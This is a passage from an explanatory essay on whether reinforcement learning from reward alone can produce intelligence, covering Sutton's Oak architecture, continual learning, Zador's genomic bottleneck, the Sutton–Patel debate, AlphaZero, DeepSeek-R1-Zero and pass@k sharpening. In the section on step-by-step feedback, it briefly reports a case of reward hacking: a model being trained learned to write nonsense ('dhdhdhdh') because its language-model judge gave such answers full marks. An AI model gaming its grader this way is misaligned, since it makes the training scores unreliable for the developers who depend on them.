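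Oak also comes close to the second reading, in which the agent's own experience is its only data. The Alberta Plan favours ordinary experience over special training sets and human assistance. The plan is stricter than the 2025 essay, whose main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs.

However, people would still supply much of the agent's structure. The 2021 paper suggested that abilities such as planning would develop because they help an agent earn reward, whereas Oak starts with a planner and machinery for inventing subtasks and learning options. This is consistent with Sutton's remark that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. If Oak worked, it would show that reward is enough for an agent with this design, and its success would be due in large part to the design.

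### What still lacks an algorithm

Sutton is open about the gaps. His assessments in the Alberta Plan and in later talks come to roughly this:

| Step | State of the methods |
|---|---|
| Policy and value function | The best understood part, but unreliable in neural networks that keep learning |
| Constructing features | Many ideas, no agreed algorithm |
| Ranking features | Depends on knowing how useful each feature is to the later steps |
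| Posing subtasks | A definite formula, tested in small worlds |
| Learning options | Standard algorithms, with the same weakness in neural networks |
| Learning models | Clear in principle, but difficult and little explored |
| Planning | Works in small worlds; no good general method for large, uncertain ones |
| Discarding | Has to wait for the other steps |

Most of the entries in the table result from two problems: neural networks don't learn reliably for long periods, and nobody knows a good general way to generate new features. Sutton told the MIT audience that researchers have needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still don't have it. He gave this as the main reason he could not show large-scale examples of Oak.

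Sutton sometimes overstates how little other people have done. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, he said that the field has no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he admitted that this might be a strange claim. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, did this in Go, chess and Atari games. Sutton's cofounder Khurram Javed made the more defensible claim that no agent has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself. MuZero is not a counterexample to that claim, because its model predicted the results of single moves.

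### Losing old skills and failing to learn new ones

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a network learns something new. A network stores its knowledge in millions or billions of weights, and each weight contributes to many skills. If a kitchen robot adjusts all its weights after one bad omelette, it may also change how it makes soup.

Developers usually avoid this by training on large, mixed batches of examples. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a company that updates its code-completion model with data from many users at once. A household robot with a single stream of experience has no such batch.

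Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own *step size*, which controls how far the weight moves after an error. Weights that hold settled knowledge would hardly move, while others would change quickly. The agent would have to learn the step sizes too. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS abstract for one of his talks, proposes learning them by "online cross-validation", which means testing what the agent has learned so far against each new experience.

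*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network that has learned many things gradually gets worse at learning new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* study that Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. They reset its output layer before each task and tested it only on the current one, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score.

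The network got 89% of test images right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. The problem persisted across many changes to the network and its training method. A simulated four-legged robot, trained by RL to walk while the friction of the floor kept changing, also did well at first and then got worse. Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding to their inputs and the weights had grown large.

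Ordinary training, called backpropagation, starts with random weights and then only adjusts them. As Sutton explains it, the initial randomness gives the network a variety of units to build on, and training gradually uses that variety up. *Continual backpropagation* keeps adding more:

1. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects later units.
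2. At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the units with the lowest scores, leaving out those too new to judge.
3. It gives each chosen unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. Normal training then determines whether the new unit becomes useful.

In a layer of 500 units, a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update would replace one unit every 200 updates. With this method, the network kept learning well throughout the series of tasks. Simpler remedies, such as keeping the weights small and adding a little random noise, also helped considerably. Dohare and colleagues concluded that only methods that continually add variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely.

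Continual backpropagation is a small working example of Oak's second and last steps, because it generates new units and discards poor ones. But it generates them at random, which is probably an inefficient way to find something as specific as "the door is locked". It also doesn't prevent forgetting, and could make it worse. A unit that matters only when there is a fire would contribute little on ordinary days, so the algorithm might replace it.

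Research since then has mostly concerned step sizes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that RL systems should keep learning after deployment, cites a 2024 experiment by Degris and others on Adam and RMSProp, two widely used training methods that adjust step sizes automatically. Both proved unsuitable for adjusting step sizes in a simple continual task. This supports Sutton's view that standard methods are inadequate, but it doesn't show that his replacements work in large networks. Javed also says that developers couldn't apply the new algorithms to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else.

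### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed think an agent must never stop learning because the world is always far more complex than the agent, a claim they call the *big world hypothesis*. Their simplest argument for it is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex minds can't fully model each other, and each also has to deal with the rest of the world. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is.

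Suppose a kitchen robot can store only one number for how much salt to use. It spends alternate months with two families, one that likes 2 grams in its soup and one that likes 8. The best fixed setting is 5 grams, which is wrong by 3 grams every day. A robot that keeps adjusting would be nearly right after a few days with each family, so it gains by continuing to learn even though neither family's taste changes.

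A robot with room for two numbers could store both tastes and stop learning. Under the big world hypothesis, no agent can do this for long, because there are always more homes than it has room for numbers. Researchers have often studied the hypothesis by putting an artificial limit on the agent's size. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the agent part of the environment it is learning about, which constrains the agent however large it is.

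The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it does not settle how an agent should keep learning. As the 2025 essay acknowledged, a language model with fixed weights can still learn from the text it is reading. Developers also regularly retrain and replace their models. Javed agrees that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but he thinks that weights must change too. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for their whole lives. Whether notes and occasional retraining could achieve the same is unknown and probably depends on how quickly the agent's situation changes.

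### Synthetic data and simulators

Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data on the basis of the same hypothesis. A program that generates data describes a small world, and will get the real one wrong. Sutton doubts that any program could generate accurate data about the wear in a robot's motors, or about what an investor across the table is thinking. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to fly by echolocation using synthetic data, a developer would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

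Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation and then adjusted their systems for real roads, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and repeatedly find and correct their differences from reality. He would rather have the agent learn its own world model and correct it whenever a prediction fails.

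His answer is a good argument about the resources simulation requires, but he concedes that simulation can work. The objection is also much weaker where a simulator can be exact. The rules of Go are complete, and a proof checker doesn't approximate mathematics, so data from either is as good as real data. Sutton says such problems are easier because the model is already known.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train agents in simulation, which may conflict with Oak less than it seems to. A simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect if the agent can keep learning after it leaves the simulation. Javed doesn't object to any amount of training before deployment, provided that learning continues afterwards, and Sutton expects people to copy experienced robots instead of training each one from scratch. The disagreement is mainly about whether engineers can build simulated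 worlds rich enough to teach an agent how to learn, and neither company has yet shown an agent that settles the question.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on 13 July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that both left Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. Oak Lab is based in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Sutton said current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The founders plan to keep the company small at first and to draw most of the initial team from people who have worked on these ideas for years.

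Their long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 a decade from now. The two founders speak of five to ten years, but at that rate efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years.

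Oak Lab's first research post deals with a much smaller problem. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes tests of NetworkIDBD, which adapts IDBD, an algorithm Sutton invented decades ago, to neural networks. IDBD raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections keep going in the same direction, and lowers it when they cancel out. Suppose a robot is learning to predict when toast will be ready from the toaster's dial and the flicker of a lamp. Corrections to the dial's weight will mostly go in the same direction, while corrections to the lamp's weight will vary at random, so the robot learns to ignore the lamp. In Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD found the real pattern in noisy data where the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, fitted the noise. NetworkIDBD also learns from one example at a time, without storing any for later.

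This result is useful for Oak, which needs thousands of predictions that stay accurate without constant retraining. But it concerns the first steps of the Alberta Plan, and Oak is the eleventh step. The theory of options has been well developed since 1999, yet Sutton and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that researchers had rarely used options, partly because there are so many possible ones. Their method reduces that problem to choosing good features, but there is still no agreed algorithm for choosing them.

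Sceptics can therefore point out that nobody has shown a complete Oak agent at scale, while systems trained on human text already do much useful work. Javed replies that a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and that large AI companies can't accept this because they have products to sell. That may be true, but Oak's supporters could use the same argument to excuse poor results for a long time. A better early test would be whether an agent in a small world could run all eight steps at once, find the hallway without help and plan faster because of it.

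## Whether trial and error needs a head start from human data

An Oak agent would know nothing about its world at the start, and the system that Ineffable Intelligence plans to build would have no pretraining. The 2021 argument gives such designs only limited support. If it is right, the *best* policy in a rich environment would be an intelligent one, but a learner still has to find that policy, and most policies are very different from it. Silver and colleagues say that the speed at which abilities emerge depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's *inductive biases*, the assumptions it starts with. Many researchers think that a learner would never start making progress without a head start from human data.

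### Thirty choices and one reward

Suppose a kitchen robot is trying to make a soufflé. This takes 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to separate the eggs and whether to open the oven door halfway through. Only one sequence of choices works, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if the soufflé rises and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a billion (2³⁰) attempts. At one soufflé an hour, that would take roughly 120,000 years. The failures don't help it much, because getting 29 choices right earns the same zero as getting none right.

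Now suppose the robot has copied human cooks well enough to get each choice right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting all 30 right is 0.9³⁰, or about one in 24, so it should succeed within about a day. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful choices more likely.

A robot that starts from nothing can also do well if it finds out after every choice whether it was right. Guessing at random, it needs two tries per choice on average, or about 60 for the whole recipe. Each try is a single choice, so this is only as much work as making two soufflés. Starting from nothing is therefore practical when feedback comes at every step, but not when it comes only at the end of a long task.

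Most real tasks are more forgiving than this one, since many recipes make a good soufflé and a half-risen soufflé could earn half the reward. But real tasks can also offer far more than two options at each step. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, worked there on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent that presses keys at random earns rewards too rarely to learn, however much computing power it uses. Developers now train agents to use computers, but they start from a language model.

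Copying also helps with tasks nobody has done before, if they resemble familiar ones. If 25 of the choices are familiar and the robot must guess the other five, it will still succeed about once in 450 attempts.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory gives a more general version of this argument. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides this many bits on average:

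H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no reward gives the robot at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, and only when half of its attempts succeed. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always a predictable "no".

| Chance of getting each choice right | Attempts per success | Average information per attempt |
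|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07 billion | 0.00000003 bits |
| 70% | 44,000 | 0.0004 bits |
| 80% | 810 | 0.014 bits |
| 90% | 24 | 0.25 bits |
| 98% | 1.8 | 0.99 bits |

The recipe contains 30 bits of information, one for each choice. A robot that chooses at random needs about a billion attempts to find the recipe, while one complete demonstration by a cook provides all 30 bits.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies the argument to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model can learn up to 16 bits of information from each token early in pretraining, and about 3 near the end. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and perhaps a million on the longest tasks. Ord concludes that RL on the longest tasks provides about a millionth as much information as pretraining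 for the same computation.

Yet RL has improved language models a great deal, often within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is possible because a pass or fail result carries little information, but all of it concerns the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text, such as the exact wording of a sentence halfway through a document, has nothing to do with any particular task. Ord concedes a similar point, and adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn.

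This explains why RL works well on a pretrained model, but it doesn't help a learner that starts from nothing. The same 2026 essay argues that RL can make only changes that require few bits of information, and that learning a language requires far too many. It also argues that larger networks helped language models much more than older game-playing agents because the agents received too little information to make much use of the extra capacity.

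Ord suspects that the shortage limits how broad an agent's abilities are more than how good it gets at any one task. RL has produced programs that play one game far better than any person, but he thinks it is poor at producing general ability. Patel put a version of this point to Sutton in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, an interview from September 2025. Sutton replied that the designers of those programs never tried to build one agent for every game, and that for a person, chess and Atari are different situations in a single life. So nothing in RL rules out a general agent. But Sutton also said that researchers have no good automatic way to make what an agent learns in one situation carry over well to another, and a general agent would need its learning to carry over.

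### Learning from more than the reward

The limit of one bit per attempt applies to a learner that uses only the final result. Silver and colleagues had already suggested that an agent could also learn from its observations and value estimates. Sutton gave Patel a fuller answer. He said "We learn from all the data" and described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out what situation the agent is in, and a *transition model*, his term for a world model. The transition model learns mostly from what the agent senses, and reward is only a small part of what it has to predict.

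This is a good reply, because the robot could learn from a hundred failed soufflés that beaten egg whites hold air and that they collapse when the oven door opens, even if it never earned a reward. It could then plan its next attempt instead of guessing. A single camera image can contain far more than one bit of information, so the shortage Ord describes comes from how developers now train language models, not from RL in general.

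Value estimates can speed up learning after a first success, but they can't do much to bring one about. Until its first soufflé rises, the robot has no evidence that any situation is better than another. Sutton's example of the speed-up is a chess player who captures a piece. The player's estimate of winning goes up, which immediately reinforces the capture, long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process keeps the founder of a company going for ten years. Karpathy doubts that value estimates explain ten-year projects, and thinks that people hardly use RL for problem-solving at all.

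An agent that starts from nothing has to learn mostly through prediction at first. This is compatible with reward being the agent's only final objective, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that trial and error for reward produces the agent's abilities.

Developers could instead supply feedback at every step, but Karpathy told Patel that this is difficult because someone or something has to decide how much credit a partial solution deserves. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem is much easier. Without a judge for the steps, RL makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the wrong turns, which he compares to "sucking supervision through a straw". Laboratories have tried using language models as judges. In one case he described, the model being trained learned to write solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" because the judge gave them full marks.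 Developers can correct each error they find, but the corrected judge will have others.

### What animals have at birth

Sutton told Patel that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, which seems to show that experience is enough. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks animals learn much less than Sutton's example suggests. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) points out that colts walk within hours of birth and that spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

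Natural selection often favours innate skill. Zador imagines two species that end up equally capable. One has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to a better result, as when each animal has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

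In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an RL agent does. He thinks that much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest is closer to fine-tuning. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on the internet, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution." He calls the resulting systems ghosts rather than animals because they are built from documents to imitate people.

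However, evolution can't have passed on knowledge in the way pretraining does. Zador estimates that the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly half a million times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a plan of the finished one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how such a small genome could specify such a complex circuit.

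Patel used the bottleneck against Karpathy, arguing that if the genome is so small, evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. The sizes support Patel, since Ord estimates GPT-4, a language model from 2023, at about 3 × 10¹³ bits, nearly 4,000 times the capacity of the genome. Karpathy accepted part of the objection, but answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general circuits for solving problems and for learning from the text in front of it. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the circuits, which he calls a "cognitive core". Nobody has yet shown how to separate the two cleanly.

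A defender of reward can answer, as the 2021 paper does, that evolution itself maximises reward. Zador similarly describes an outer loop, in which evolution adjusts the genome across generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns during its life. If both loops count, reward did produce intelligence without any human data. But the outer loop took quadrillions of lives over hundreds of millions of years. Zador says artificial evolution might be much faster, but he does not estimate by how much.

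So animals are poor evidence that a single agent can learn everything within one lifetime. Nor are they good evidence that the head start has to come from people, since squirrels evolved theirs without human data. A designer could supply the innate part by hand, as Sutton does when he gives Oak a planner and a way of creating subtasks. His five pages of code would be far smaller than the gigabyte in a genome, although much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

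### What Sutton and Patel disagreed about

In the interview, Patel defended the usual way of building language models. His argument had three steps:

1. Learning to predict human text gives a model sensible ways of approaching many problems.
2. The model therefore gets some answers right when it first tries a task.
3. Reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

Sutton rejected the first step because, he said, a language model has no goal, and without a goal there is no better or worse thing to say. He follows John McCarthy in holding that intelligence is about achieving goals. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a goal, Sutton replied that a model does not influence the tokens it predicts. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that such a model is "in some way given that goal to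 find the proof", but he said that mathematics is a matter of calculation, while an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

Sutton is right about pretraining, but his concession about mathematics supports most of Patel's argument. Developers can add a goal after pretraining, and they now do so for software and web searches as well as proofs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical review of the interview, describes Sutton's position as a form of essentialism, because it denies that language models can do things people can see them doing, on the grounds that the models lack a supposedly necessary ingredient.

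They also disagreed about whether language models have a model of the world. Sutton said these systems predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel answered that one can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that the model would give an answer, but said it would not be surprised if the answer was wrong, and would not change as a result.

Whether a model can predict events is a different question from whether it corrects itself when its predictions turn out wrong. Patel has the better case on the first, because people write about what happened as well as what they think. To predict the end of "I opened the oven door too early and the soufflé…", a model must have learned something about soufflés. On the second, the model can correct itself within a conversation, as Patel said, but its weights normally stay the same. One commenter on the critical review imagined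 replacing everything in the training text about the origin of life with plausible but false theories, and predicted that the model would repeat them. A student with only those books would probably do the same, but could later run an experiment and remember the result. Sutton wants machines that can do this too.

Patel and Sutton's argument about children was partly about what "imitation" means. Patel said that babies try to copy the sounds their mothers make. Sutton said that nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and that psychologists recognise no basic process of learning by imitation in animals. Karpathy sides with Sutton on this narrow point. Animals watch demonstrations, but nobody moves their limbs for them during training, whereas training a language model to produce a writer's exact next word is roughly like moving its limbs for it. He suggests that it would be closer to human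 learning to show the model a problem with somebody's worked example and reward it for solving the problem. That would be RL, but it would still use human data.

### What culture adds

Patel also raised the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how skills pass from one generation to the next. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to know how to find them, how to prepare the bait and how to treat the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No one could work all this out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, sometimes make a small improvement, and pass on the result.

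Sutton agreed with this account, but he considers culture a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that all animals share. Earlier in the interview, Patel had said that researchers should study what makes humans special, because no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there".

Patel (2025) is right to look at people here, because human intelligence is the main example of general intelligence we have. Much of what people can do depends on language, tools and knowledge that they did not invent. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel estimates that thousands and perhaps millions of people contributed to any given field. If cooks passed on the soufflé recipe, a newcomer who knew 29 of the steps would need only two guesses for the last. A person who had to learn everything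 from their own experience would be much less capable than the people we know.

The first humans had no store of human knowledge to learn from. They built culture from what they tried and noticed, so in principle a population of agents could build its own. Developers could also copy an experienced agent, which is impossible with a child, and Sutton expects this to save more effort than learning from people would. Copying would spread what the first agent learned with almost no effort, but it would not reduce the effort that agent needed to learn it, and human culture took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate.

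### Whether imitation can be a starting point

Patel called the pretrained model a *prior*, meaning a set of initial beliefs that later evidence can correct. Sutton objected that a belief must be about something that makes it true or false. In his view, there is no right thing to say in a conversation, so the model has no *ground truth* and its habits can't be a prior for anything.

But an agent can form useful habits before the ground truth is available. The robot that copied human cooks had no reward at the time, but its habits were very useful once it was rewarded for a risen soufflé. Sutton himself said that people can give an agent prior knowledge if a reward exists to check it against. Developers do this when they apply RL to a pretrained model. Patel later compared pretraining to a dairy heating its milk, which is useful even though people drink the milk cold.

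In the same follow-up, Patel went further and argued that imitation is a form of RL in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

The mathematics supports him up to a point. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the word the writer actually used, and suppose that an RL version pays 1 for guessing this word and 0 for any other. The average change that each method makes to the model's weights is proportional to:

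- RL: ∇p
- Imitation: ∇ log p = ∇p / p

Here ∇p (the gradient of p) is the direction in which p rises fastest. Both methods push the weights in the same direction, but the imitation update is 1/p times as large. For an untrained model that gives 100,000 tokens equal chances, it is 100,000 times as large. An RL learner has to produce the right token by chance before it can learn from it, while an imitator is shown the token straight away.

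The comparison also ignores the consequences of mistakes. A mistake at the robot's third choice in the soufflé task changes what it faces at the fourth, but a wrong prediction in pretraining changes nothing that follows, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. The "reward" in pretraining also measures agreement with a writer, who may be wrong. If pretraining counted as RL, language models would already learn "from reward alone", and that phrase would no longer distinguish one approach from another. Patel's comparison is more useful for the modest point that developers can move the same network gradually from predicting single words to completing whole tasks.

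Sutton's remaining argument is historical. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, because building in human discoveries gets in the way. Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the human knowledge and are then overtaken by people whose methods scale better.

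Patel replies with an analogy from OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who compared human text to fossil fuel. Both are in limited supply, but Patel doubts that civilisation could have got from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuels. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build systems that follow Sutton's approach.

The soufflé example can show when a human head start would do harm. Suppose that cooks make the same mistake at five of the 30 steps, and that the robot, having copied them, makes the right choice at each of those steps only 1% of the time. At each of the other 25 steps, it makes the right choice 90% of the time. It will succeed about once in 140 billion attempts, which is about 130 times less often than if it chose at random. But if the designer makes the robot try the less common option at each step at least 10% of the time,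 it will succeed about once in 1.4 million attempts, and copying is again far better than choosing at random. A few shared errors are therefore a reason to limit how closely an agent copies people, but only a weak reason to train it without human data.

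## What experiments show about learning with and without human data

Most of the best-known systems that learned a difficult skill without human examples did so in games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a database of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go that a programmer could write down. AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

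### Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone

The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero compares learning from people with learning from experience. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in expert games. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

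The two networks had the same design, so this is good evidence that imitation alone achieves less than learning from experience can. It doesn't show that starting from human games does harm, because the imitating network never went on to learn by playing against itself.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to be both general and strong, since earlier chess and shogi programs relied on methods specific to each game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. Much of AlphaZero's strength must therefore have come from what its network had learned about which positions were worth examining. But the researchers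 trained a separate network for each game, so each trained player could play only one.

Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well, for reasons that don't apply in a kitchen. Their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate them without error and play millions of games quickly, and every game ends with a clear result. Self-play also solves the problem of the soufflé robot, which may never succeed and so may never get a reward to learn from. When a program plays itself at Go, one side wins every game, even if both sides move at random, so the reward is informative from the start. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner.

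### A learning rule that people did not write

People still wrote AlphaZero's learning algorithm, the procedure that turns wins and losses into changes to the network. A Google DeepMind team that included Silver and Singh had a computer learn this procedure too. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. It works like this:

1. A large population of agents starts playing, each in its own game.
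2. A shared *meta-network* determines how each agent changes after each experience. Its weights are random at first, so the early changes are useless.
3. The software measures how well the agents do and calculates which small change to the meta-network would have raised their scores.
4. It makes that change, and the agents continue with a slightly better learning rule.

The team first ran this process on 57 Atari games. Notes on the paper by davidlxu (2026) report that the resulting rule scored an average of 13.86 on those games, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This was higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The rule also worked in two other collections of games that were not used to discover it. When the team added those collections to the training set, it got a stronger rule, which it tested on a survival game, a dungeon game and a puzzle about pushing boxes.

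DiscoRL supports one part of the learning conjecture, because a wider variety of environments produced a better learner. The process used no recordings of human play, and it resembles Zador's outer loop, in which evolution adjusts how animals learn. DiscoRL is a broadly useful way of learning, but each new agent begins with no knowledge and learns only one game. Its environments are also all simulators in which people have already defined the score. Nobody has yet shown an agent that started from nothing and came close to a language model's range of abilities.

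### What "zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that many people took as evidence that reward alone can teach reasoning. The company trained a language model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, code and logic. The model earned one part of its reward for a correct final answer or code that passed a set of tests, and the other part for writing out its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek did not show the model worked solutions in this phase or judge its individual steps.

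The score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own work, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either behaviour directly.

The "zero" in R1-Zero, as in Olmo 3's RL-Zero, means only that the training between pretraining and RL was skipped. Before RL, R1-Zero's pretrained model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens and could solve nearly one in six AIME problems on the first attempt.

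R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work may not have been new either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 2,048 answers to each of the hardest AIME questions from a different pretrained model, without any RL. Some of the correct answers contained long reasoning in which the model reconsidered earlier steps. People also reconsider their steps in writing, so a model can learn the habit from text. R1-Zero therefore shows that a very simple reward can make a pretrained model much better at reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model's ability to reason came from the reward.

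### AlphaProof's proofs

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind theorem prover, is closer to AlphaZero because its reward is exact. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. After starting with 100,000 human proofs, it produced a hundred million more in cycles. In each cycle, the program searches for a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the program learns from the proofs that pass. It may then be able to solve problems that were too hard in the previous cycle. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was enough for a silver medal.

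Human data also entered through the problems. A Go program can practise against itself, but a theorem prover needs a supply of interesting statements to prove, and random ones are mostly trivial or hopeless. Google DeepMind had a language model translate many human-written problems into Lean. AlphaProof then learned from its own experience which arguments work. The natural test would be to retrain it without the 100,000 proofs, as the Go researchers trained networks with and without human games. As it stands, the program is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its human examples.

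### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

A rise in a test score can mean two things. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers often call the latter *sharpening*. To tell them apart, they let the model try each problem many times and use a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

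pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 60%, but the model loses its rare solution to the other problem. The average scores would be:

| Attempts (k) | Pretrained model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

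Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and made similar before-and-after comparisons on code and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

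The pretrained model could have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions. Of the 25 hardest problems the model had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six such problems from AIME, a much smaller sample. The code results are more convincing, because a program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests by luck.

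Yue and colleagues also found that the pretrained model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. *Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions from a stronger one, did raise the score at every k. They conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning and that current RL doesn't. But the stronger model in their comparison was DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through a great deal of RL, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1's better reasoning came from its larger pretrained model or from that RL.

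### Evidence for sharpening since then

Verma repeated the test on a 14-billion-parameter model for about three dollars. In *What Broke & Why* he reports that RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and the scores for 4 to 16 attempts by about 4.8, but the pretrained model scored higher at 64 attempts. The replication is useful but less decisive than he claims, because it covers one model trained for 200 steps on one kind of task and can't show what longer training would do.

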